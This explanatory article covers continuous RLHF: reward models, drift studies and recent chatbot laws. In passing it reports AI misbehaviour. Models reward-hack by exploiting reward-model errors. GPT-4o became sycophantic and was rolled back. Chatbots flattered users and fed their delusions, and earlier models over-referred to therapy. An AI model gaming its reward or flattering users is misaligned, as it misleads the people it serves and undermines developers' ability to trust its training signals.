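# Continuous RLHF: retraining deployed language models on production failures and new rules

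## What continuous RLHF is and how one failure passes through it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements about its answers. Companies apply it mostly to language models, which write text by predicting it one fragment at a time, and it did much to turn them into assistants that ordinary people could use. RLHF is usually described as ending before the model is released. Continuous RLHF repeatedly retrains a model after release, on preference data from its own conversations and from rules that have changed in the meantime. Companies do this because users start asking for different things, and because a new law or an amended company rule can turn a good answer into a bad one.

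### How RLHF works

After pretraining on trillions of tokens, a language model does little except continue the text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention an internet gambling act, the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

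The later training begins with imitation, in which the company shows the model many questions with good answers. The company then uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had paid workers chat with a model that offered two answers at every turn and pick the more helpful and honest one. Comparisons work well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. The answer marked as better can still be incorrect.

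No company can have people judge every answer a model might give, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer altered to put out a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between two items, connects the numbers to the judgements. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

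P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

P depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the answers people chose, so the loss is largest when the rejected answer scores far above the chosen one. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

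A reward model predicts people's preferences less accurately when they see little difference between two answers. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better. It agreed on only 54.7% of the pairs where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

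Reinforcement learning is the last step. The main model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is a stand-in for human judgement, too much training can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Bai and colleagues looked for this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training the assistant against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to train the assistant gave higher scores than the other.

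The standard restraint is a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting model

where β is a number the developers choose. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the log-probability of an answer under the new model, subtract its log-probability under the starting model, and average over the new model's answers. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, glosses the term as "but don't change the model too much". Developers disagree about how much work it does. The *Llama 2* team found it useful for stable training and against inflated scores. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001, so that a divergence of 100 cost a tenth of a point, and suspected that they could have done without it.

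### One failure, step by step

Suppose a bank runs an assistant in its app. From 1 March, a new consumer rule bars banks from suggesting new borrowing to customers who have missed a payment and requires banks to tell them about free debt advice. The assistant's training ended the previous autumn. On 3 March, a customer writes that they have missed a card payment, cannot clear the balance and want to know what to do. The assistant suggests a personal loan from the bank at a lower rate than the card's. That answer would have been fair in February, but it now breaks the rule, and the customer still gives it a thumbs-up.

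The bank's software logs the conversation, the model version, any documents the assistant looked up, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the customer's first message). It also logs the thumbs-up, which is a user signal (an action that hints at satisfaction). Another program then removes personal data by replacing the name and card number with placeholders. It has to keep the missed payment, because without it nobody could see that the answer broke a rule.

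Production traffic, the conversations and tasks users bring to a deployed model, is too large to read in full, so the bank takes a sample. Statsig's *Continuous evaluation*, a software vendor's guide, suggests sampling 1–5% at random, rising to 20% when an alert fires, with extra weight on rare paths. Without that weighting, if 40 of the bank's 200,000 daily conversations contain the forbidden advice, a random 2% sample catches fewer than one a day on average. A team that knows about the new rule can do better by pulling every conversation that mentions arrears. *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide for developers, ranks production failures above random samples as training data.

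The next step is triage, which automatically selects the sampled conversations that a person should judge. The bank gives a second language model the text of the new rule, and the model flags the 3 March conversation as a probable breach. Triage based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have missed this case because the customer was pleased.

A compliance officer opens the case and sees the masked conversation, the paragraph of the rule with its starting date, and two unlabeled answers. One is the answer the customer got, and the other comes from the same version of the assistant with the rule in its instructions. Answers from the version now in training are on-policy data. Lambert considers them particularly important because models differ in how they write, and a comparison helps most when the text is like the model's own. The officer marks which answer is better, by how much, and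 why. If both answers had broken the rule, the officer could have written a correction. Future AGI, another vendor, describes that variant, in which the failed answer becomes the rejected half of the pair and the correction becomes the chosen half.

The resulting pair has the customer's message as its prompt. The rejected answer reads, "You could move the balance to one of our personal loans and pay less interest." The chosen answer reads, "A free debt adviser can go through your options with you, and I can show you how to ask us for a payment plan."

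One pair teaches a model very little, so the officer and some colleagues judge several hundred more. Some are about mortgages or store cards, and in others the customer mentions a missed payment only in passing. They also need pairs in which a customer with no arrears asks about a loan and the better answer addresses the question directly. Otherwise the assistant may learn to avoid the subject. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem at an earlier stage of their project, when many of their models recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. They blamed too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Some of the bank's older pairs probably mark the loan offer as the better answer, which was correct at the time, and leaving them in would weaken the effect of the new ones.

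The bank now retrains the reward model on the old and new pairs together. Suppose the previous reward model scored the loan offer one point above the referral to a debt adviser, which means it predicted a 73% chance that the loan offer would be preferred. If the new model scores the loan offer two points below the referral, it predicts an 88% chance that the referral would be preferred. The bank then retrains the assistant against the new scores, with the penalty in place. It hopes the assistant will offer fewer loans to people in arrears and otherwise change little.

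The release gate, the set of tests a retrained model must pass before it replaces the current one, checks whether that hope was met. The conversation of 3 March becomes a permanent test in it. Every later version must respond to several wordings of that message by mentioning free advice and not offering credit. The bank keeps some of the wordings out of training so that the assistant cannot pass just because it was trained on them. If the rule changes again, someone has to rewrite the test.

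The gate also reruns older tests to catch forgetting, which is when a model loses earlier abilities or good behaviour as it trains on something new. *Llama 2* reports that the third version of Meta's chat model, which had learned only from samples of the second, was worse than earlier versions at rhyming lines in poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions for training. The gate should not rely on the reward model, because its score is what the training maximised, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Services*, a guide from Digital Divide Data, which sells preference data.

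If the new version passes, the bank first releases it to perhaps 1% of customers, often as an A/B test, in which users randomly get the old or the new model. Staff compare the two versions' rates of rule breaches, complaints and requests for a human adviser. If the new version's rates remain acceptable, they release it to more customers and keep monitoring it. Its conversations go into the same log as the old version's.

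### Quicker fixes

All this takes months. *Why Your AI Model Is Always 6 Months Behind* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, describes labelling queues that last for weeks, teams that wait for a quarterly retraining cycle, and a few more weeks for evaluation, safety checks and rollout. Lambert describes a typical contract for buying judgements from outside as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early batches partly wasted. A small contract costs around $500,000. The bank can't wait that long to apply a rule in force on 1 March, so it will try a faster method first.

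It can add a sentence to the system prompt the same day. Lambert lists patching behaviour as an ordinary use of system prompts. It can also add a filter, a separate program that checks each answer and blocks any that offer credit to someone in arrears. Neither changes the model, so the loan offers come back if the sentence or filter is removed.

If the assistant had copied its advice from an outdated product guide, the fault would lie in the guide, and the bank should replace it instead of retraining the model. Encord, which makes data-labelling tools, treats maintaining retrieved sources as separate from changing behaviour through RLHF, and Statsig advises teams to label each failure by root cause early on. Rolling back to the previous version helps when an update caused the problem. According to Toloka, a data-labelling company, OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025 after an added reward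 based on user feedback had made the model sycophantic. Rolling back would not help the bank, because every earlier version of its model predates the rule.

Retraining is worthwhile when a failure persists after these fixes, for instance because customers keep finding wordings for which the instruction fails, or because the system prompt has collected so many patches that they interfere with one another. If adding one sentence to the prompt makes the model follow the rule for every wording in the test set, the bank has little reason to retrain for this rule alone.

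### From weekly updates to a standing service

Repeated rounds of RLHF are nearly as old as RLHF for assistants. Bai and colleagues called their version "iterated online RLHF". For about five weeks, they updated their reward models and assistants roughly weekly, had the same kind of paid workers use the new assistants, and collected 22,000 more comparisons, all about helpfulness. They reasoned that a reward model becomes unreliable on answers better than those it was trained on, and that only a stronger assistant can produce such answers for people to judge. Each round trained a new model on the enlarged dataset, even though "online" might suggest that one model kept learning.

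The researchers tested the idea by training two assistants with identical settings on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the earliest phase of collection, and the other came in equal parts from the early, middle and weekly-update phases. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant, so the gain did not come from having more data. But the workers' ratings did not match the reward models' predictions, and the researchers thought the quality of their workforce had probably improved over time.

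Meta worked on a larger scale. *Llama 2* describes collecting judgements in weekly batches, 14 in all by Lambert's count, and using the total of more than 1.4 million comparisons to train five successive versions of the model. Before each new round, the team collected fresh comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Both projects are good evidence that fresh comparisons improve a model over a few weeks or months. But they used hired annotators and models still under development, and neither followed a released model through months of real use or had to deal with a rule that changed.

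Developers have since combined human preferences with other training signals. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to judge harm by picking the answer that better fitted a written principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but fairly free of systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of the two they use. Developers later added rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge uses to score answers to a single prompt. For mathematics and code, they can often drop the judge and reward a correct result or a passed test. Lambert observes that human preferences are still used, but that they now change slowly and outside the industry's main focus. A bank building its loop today would probably mix these methods. It could use "does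 not offer credit" and "mentions free debt advice" as a rubric, so that the officers could focus on cases where the rule is hard to apply.

Companies that sell data, labelling and software for such projects now say that businesses should run the loop permanently. Onrec's *RLHF in Production* (2026), an article on a recruitment-industry site, calls for feedback to be "a governed system, rather than a one-time training step", with automatic scoring for routine answers and experts for ambiguous and risky ones. It says this reduces the risk of unpredictable behaviour after deployment. Digital Divide Data wants alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, to be "a continuous function rather than a one-time job", in which every failure found in evaluation leads to a request for new preference data. Snowflake's *RLHF* compares the process to a feedback loop, and Centific's *RLHF &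 Preference Optimization* advertises "Continuous Alignment Loops" for models whose tools and risks keep changing. The usual argument is drift, and iMerit, also a data vendor, warns that users' questions and their idea of a good answer move away from the data a model learned from, which can lead to poor alignment. datascale-ai's *Online Feedback Loops and Knowledge Updates* adds that the real range of problems appears only after launch.

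The combined claim is that a released model becomes misaligned unless its owner keeps retraining it, and that retraining it on its failures prevents this. Most of those making this claim have something to sell, and neither Onrec nor Digital Divide Data supports it with measurements from a released model. Onrec also warns that errors compound from one round of training to the next if reviewers apply inconsistent standards or the reward model drifts from its original aims.

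## Theory and measurement: why a released model can fall out of alignment

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same after release unless somebody changes them. Given the same prompt, a stored copy of the model will produce the same answers with the same probabilities ten years from now, so when a vendor talks about drift, it is fair to ask what has changed.

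Usually it is something other than the weights. How many bad answers an assistant gives depends on what people ask as well as on how the model responds:

share of bad answers = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of requests of that kind × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose the bank's assistant fails on 2% of routine questions and 10% of questions about debt. If debt questions make up 5% of its traffic, 2.4% of its answers are bad. If hard times raise the share of debt questions to 15%, the figure rises to 3.2%, although the model still answers every question as it did before. This is input drift, a change in what users ask or how they ask it. Standard drift, a change in which answers count as good, changes the failure rates themselves. The loan offer was a fair answer until 1 March, when it became a breach of a rule, although the model's weights had not changed.

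Changes to the product around the model can also greatly affect its behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with GPT-4o through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and held fourteen long conversations with each version. The API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour per turn, such as flattery and support for the delusions. The website version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. The researchers relied on OpenAI's statement that both versions used the same model. If that is true, the differences came from the system prompt, filters and other software around the model.

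Finally, the maker can replace the model. Many businesses rent a model through an API, where the same model name may refer to different weights from one month to the next. This is the only case in which the objection about fixed weights is entirely wrong, because the weights do change.

The data a company needs depends on which of these changes occurred. After input drift, its old preference pairs are still right but cover too few of the new questions. After standard drift, some of the old pairs are wrong. If the product or the rented model changed, the company may need no new pairs.

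### How a reward model goes stale

The reward model also goes stale during repeated RLHF, becoming less reliable as training moves the main model's answers away from those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to this shift and shows that a reward model fitted in the usual way to the old answers does not settle on the right parameters for the new ones, however many old comparisons it has. The paper's method refits the reward model during training, giving more weight to old answers that the current model would be likely to write. Refitting once every several updates was enough to beat standard methods at summarisation and chat.

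Other experiments support the same conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared reward models that were accurate on a public dataset of other models' answers with ones that were accurate on answers from the model being trained. Those that were accurate only on the public dataset trained the model poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapted the reward model to the latest answers from the model being trained, throughout training, and that model improved faster.

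This problem depends on how much training the company does, and very little on how much time passes. If a company leaves its model alone for a year, the model's answers to familiar prompts stay the same, and the reward model scores them as accurately as before. Retraining changes the answers, and the reward model scores the new ones less accurately. Continuous RLHF therefore creates part of its own demand for fresh comparisons, and that part is not evidence that the released model needed retraining.

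### Preferences that vary with time

Retraining also has to account for old judgements that no longer hold. Ordinary preference training gives a preference pair from two years ago the same weight as one from last week, and treats any conflict between them as noise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed a method that takes the date of each pair into consideration. Their example is a question about how good language models are at mathematics, which should be answered quite differently in 2025 than in 2020.

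The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each answer, take its log-probability under the model in training and subtract its log-probability under the starting model. The margin m is this figure for the chosen answer minus the same figure for the rejected one, times a constant that limits how far the model moves. DPO minimises

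loss = sum over pairs of −log σ(m)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, with m in place of the gap between two reward scores. Son and colleagues let the underlying reward depend on time, so that the probability that a person prefers A to B in period t is σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)). Their non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) aims at the preferences of the present period T and discounts older pairs:

loss = sum over pairs of −γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(m)

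Here t is the period in which someone judged the pair, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method reduces to ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, a pair from the latest period has a weight of 1, and its weight halves about every 13.5 periods and falls to about a tenth after 45. That halving takes about three months if a period is a week, and more than a year if it is a month.

Son and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the method's regret, the gap in expected reward between the trained model and the best available model for the present. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is

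d × √B × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B caps the total distance that people's true preferences have moved. Four times as much drift doubles the limit, and it takes sixteen times as many pairs to halve it. When preferences stand still, standard methods have a limit that halves with only four times as many pairs.

The proof applies to a simplified class of models and requires some pairs from every period. It also assumes B is known, and the recommended discount, γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), depends on B, so a company would have to know how much preferences drift before setting the discount. If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, B grows along with the archive, and collecting more pairs eventually stops lowering the limit.

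The researchers trained a small version of Llama 2 on data with artificial preference drift. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 pairs at random over 100 periods. One reward model picked the better answers before a switch date and a different one picked them afterwards. The trained model had to predict the newer choices in period 101. With the switch at period 81, only a fifth of the pairs followed the new preferences, but a discount of 0.95 gives that fifth about 65% of the total weight. When the switch came late and reversed most pairs, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20%. When it reversed 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two did equally well.

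In another experiment, the preferred answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Stating the time period in the prompt hardly helped. When preferences did not drift, discounting older data did no harm.

These are good results for a method that adds only one number, but the drift was artificial, and for one dataset the researchers calculated the discount from the switch date, which they knew. They also assumed that prompts do not drift. The bank would gain little from NS-DPO, since it knows when its rule changed and can search for the pairs that break the new one. With a weekly discount of 0.95, loan offers judged in early December would still have about half their weight in March. The bank would do better to delete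 or relabel only those pairs, because many old judgements, such as those about explaining an overdraft clearly, are still valid. Discounting by age makes more sense for slow changes that nobody can date.

### Two arguments for systems that keep adapting

A model trained with NS-DPO still stops learning on release. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that many systems should never stop learning. The argument covers reinforcement learning in general, including robots and ride-hailing. It applies where the world is too complex for a system ever to act optimally and some signal of success, such as a click or an accepted suggestion, keeps arriving after release.

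In such settings, they argue, a system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts people's tastes. Outside conditions and goals also change, and situations arise that no finite training could have covered. A system that receives a signal about all this but doesn't learn from it performs worse than it could. Behdin and colleagues depict the usual practice as a sawtooth, in which performance declines until it crosses a threshold, people retrain the system, and performance starts to decline again.

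The sawtooth is a sketch, not measured data. Their demonstration uses a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, where a fixed controller fails as friction builds up but one that keeps learning can handle it. They also cite Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders learns from each outcome and increased revenue by more than $30 million a year.

Behdin and colleagues themselves raise the most damaging objection, that the signal may be unreliable. They respond by limiting their claim to signals a company can trust. Lyft can count completed rides, but the bank had a thumbs-up for an answer that broke a consumer rule. A model that learned directly from such signals would have offered more loans. Continuous RLHF therefore places experts and a release gate between the signal and the weights. But Behdin and colleagues want the system itself to decide when and how to learn, and they see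 retraining that people schedule and supervise as the old sawtooth. Their argument supports the premise that the world changes after release much more than it supports expert-led retraining.

They also argue that a fixed model either gets worse as its surroundings change or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a fair response to the view that a fixed model is safer because a company can test it thoroughly before release, but a model that updates itself every day also needs daily testing.

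Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, are concerned with values. All three work at Google DeepMind, and their worry is that a personal assistant that has learned someone's past values will hold the person to them. In their mathematical model, a user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values and society's norms are all points in an abstract space. At every step the user moves a little towards the norms and a little towards the assistant's estimate, and the estimate moves a little towards the user. If the norms move at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by

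lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user, λ is how fast its estimate updates, and w is how readily the user learns from society. At the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind. With no pull from the assistant, the lag would be 20 steps. An assistant that updates five times as fast brings it down to 24. In simulations of sudden change, users with a strong pull from their assistants also took longer to catch up, and they kept using assistants that had gone stale along with them.

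This apparent case for frequent updating assumes that current norms are the right ones. In the model, people score higher the closer they are to those norms, so anything that slows their adjustment counts as a loss. A person who refused to join in a wave of persecution would score badly. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, and they warn that fast updates could make an assistant swing back and forth. Their assistants also follow one user each, whereas a company that retrains a single model for everyone has to choose whose change of values to follow. When the researchers added central values set by the developer, different groups were drawn towards a single norm.

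### Meta's reward models, batch by batch

Meta has published one of the few direct tests of whether preference data go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company repeatedly retrained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024 the team trained four reward models, each on all the preference pairs collected up to a given date, and tested every model on four batches of pairs. The scores below are the share of pairs on which the reward model's choice matched the annotator's, so guessing would score 0.5. They are for static chats, in which annotators judged answers at the end of a finished conversation.

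| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October 2024 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November 2024 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December 2024 | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing in less than a month. On a second set of pairs, from annotators who chatted with the characters live, its score fell from 0.608 on its own batch to between 0.500 and 0.513 on the next three.

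However, the September reward model did as well in December as in October, so the fall in scores doesn't look like ageing. If time were the cause, the scores should have kept falling. The large gap is between the batches a reward model was trained on and those it wasn't. Some of that gap may come from features that pairs in a batch share, such as annotators and filters, and any overlap between training and test pairs would widen it. Meta was also releasing new chat models during these months, so later batches probably contained answers from models that the September reward model had never scored. The team changed the questions it put to annotators, too, as it added features such as image generation.

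A reversal of annotators' standards is the least likely explanation. The December model scored 0.742 on the September batch, slightly above the September model's result. If December's annotators had preferred what September's rejected, training on their choices should have lowered that score. Nie and colleagues attribute this consistency to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. The table is good evidence that a reward model needs new pairs to judge new material, but it gives no reason to discard old pairs, and giving them less weight as they aged would probably have gained Meta little.

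To isolate the effect of time, Meta would have had to freeze its chat model and ask people to judge the same sort of answers again months later.

### Judges who become harder to please

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has come close to running that experiment by accident. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 of these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, and all compared pairs of fixed model versions.

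For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The researchers identified voters by network address, which is imprecise, and the data didn't include the text of the prompts. But the rise also appeared on easy prompts, in each of the seven most common languages, and in periods when the website's design did not change. The researchers attribute it to people having got used to better AI.

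In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so voters did not change their minds about which model was better. RLHF's preference pairs are comparisons of the same kind, so this suggests that rising expectations don't make old pairs outdated. Rising expectations do affect absolute judgements such as thumbs-down rates, so a company that tracks those could conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge a frozen reference model in the same period and correcting for the change in its ratings. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

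A new law, by contrast, can reverse which of two answers is better, but Arena's voters had no such rules to apply.

### What people ask for

Input drift is easy to find. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and writing text from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the change came from new users, who arrived with different habits. The study also followed about 12,000 people over time and found that individuals changed their habits very little. A company that samples only its long-standing users would therefore miss much of the shift.

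The direction of drift depends on the product. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, complex research became less common over time, while writing text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found more change within individuals than Hicke and Tomlinson did. Its participants used ChatGPT for a growing range of topics and asked it more questions about health and mental health, where a bad answer can do more damage.

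The share of work-related messages on consumer ChatGPT fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to OpenAI data reported in Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* cites an OpenAI study in which technical help fell from 12% of messages to around 5%, and images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% in a year. OpenAI's own product releases caused some of these shifts. Media use jumped in April 2025 after a new image generator came out, and reached 7.8% after another release in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the consumer figures leave out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so part of the fall in technical questions may come from programmers moving to another product.

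None of these studies shows that answers got worse as a result. In the Copilot data, the share of completed tasks rose slightly, although a language model graded the tasks and often disagreed with human annotators. Input drift does harm only when it brings more requests that the model handles badly, and a company can find that out only by checking the model's answers to the new requests.

### Services that changed under the same name

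Most studies of "drift" in AI services measure updates by the maker. In the best-known early example, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. OpenAI had put new versions behind the same product names, and the March version would have behaved the same way if tested again in June. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the three researchers also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. To support a claim of drift, a measured change has to exceed this kind of noise.

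Later studies have found larger and faster changes. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues reran an independent benchmark's August tests of GPT-5 under the same API name. The model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed, while GPT-4o had hardly changed. An unannounced update seems to have made GPT-5 much better.

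For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and counted refusals. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers noted political events at the time that might explain the changes but could not confirm the cause.

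Businesses often guard against changes to a model by using a dated version, which the maker promises not to alter. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) casts some doubt on that promise. The study used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to evaluate an AI agent, and measured how strongly the evaluator and the agent's preferences were linked. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce eight exact zeros, and this is a single case.

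Day-to-day changes tend to be smaller. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to rate the same presidential actions every day. After 25 days, four of the chatbots had changed their ratings by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. On any one day, their ratings differed from other chatbots' by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Updates could explain some of the movement, as could news the chatbots found by searching the web.

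A new model can be less trustworthy than the one it replaces. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, and nearly half of the changes were declines. A business whose assistant starts to misbehave should therefore check whether its supplier has changed the model before blaming users or paying for new preference data.

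### The missing rate of decay

To decide how often to retrain, the bank would want to know how many more bad answers its assistant will give each month if it isn't retrained. The theories don't give that number. NS-DPO takes the amount of drift as given, Tomašev and colleagues choose how fast their norms change, and Behdin and colleagues draw a slope without units. The measurements each cover part of the problem. Arena's votes track people's standards but not those of any one company's users, the usage data track questions but not the quality of the answers, and studies of commercial services mostly record what the makers did to them.

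A company could measure the rate for its own product by keeping a frozen copy of the model and running it on each month's production traffic. Reviewers would judge the answers without knowing when users had asked the questions. Scoring new questions by the old rules would show the effect of input drift, and scoring old questions by the new rules would show the effect of standard drift. Without such a test, a weekly or quarterly retraining schedule is a guess. The test would still give the bank only part of its answer, because a monthly rate measured in February would not have predicted its overnight rule change.

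## Legal texts: rules that change after release and limits on retraining

The bank's rule took effect overnight, but the bank could have known about it long before. Governments usually publish a rule months before it applies, so companies can know in advance when this kind of standard drift will happen. Four recent rules on chatbots and image generators gave companies between 80 and 294 days' notice.

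| Rule | Signed or published | Applies from | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 80 days |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 96 days |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | 24 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 131 days |
| California's SB 1119 on children and companion chatbots | 10 September 2026 | 1 July 2027 (most duties) | 294 days |

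A company that retrains quarterly and then needs several weeks for testing could have missed the first two dates even if it had started on the day of publication.

### Answers that new rules exclude

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes bots that only do customer service, so it requires nothing of the bank. Most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Before then, no California chatbot law stopped a companion app from offering only sympathy to a user who wrote about suicide. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), requires the operator to keep a protocol against suicidal content, which must include referring such users to a crisis service. A separate program can display that referral whatever the model writes, so the operator can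 meet this part of the law without changing the model's weights.

SB 1119 goes further in restricting what the model itself may write. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI publicly supported it. The statute, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists fourteen things that companion chatbots should not do with users under 18. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent them, including disproportionate flattery, claims to have emotions and simulated romantic interest. California's companion chatbot law allows a chatbot to write "Nobody understands you the way I do" to a 15-year-old until 30 June 2027, but the new list covers that sentence from 1 July 2027. Adding a banner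 won't fix the problem, so the operator has to block the sentence or get the model to write something else.

The change also loosens some rules for a while. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin in July, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. On 1 January it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Unless another law fills the gap, those reminders will be optional for six months. A company whose written policy copied the statute line by line would drop them in January and add stricter rules in July, but keeping the reminders would be wiser.

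China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companion services from offering minors virtual partners or virtual family members, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. An app that plays a 16-year-old's older brother now breaks a specific rule on companion services, though it broke none in June. The measures also prohibit "excessively catering to users" of any age, which is much harder to turn into a test because somebody has to decide how much agreement is excessive.

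The EU example concerns images, which many chat assistants can now make. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban systems whose purpose is to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Until 2 December 2026, the AI Act did not stop a company from offering an assistant that would turn a colleague's photo into a nude, although other laws might have.

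All these rules depend on who the user is, where they live or what the product is for, while a single set of weights may serve everyone. If a company trained its model never to express affection, it would satisfy the rules for children but spoil the product for adults. It would need preference pairs for both groups, as the bank did for customers in and out of arrears, and a way to tell the model which group the user belongs to. A separate system prompt may work better for a rule that applies in only one country.

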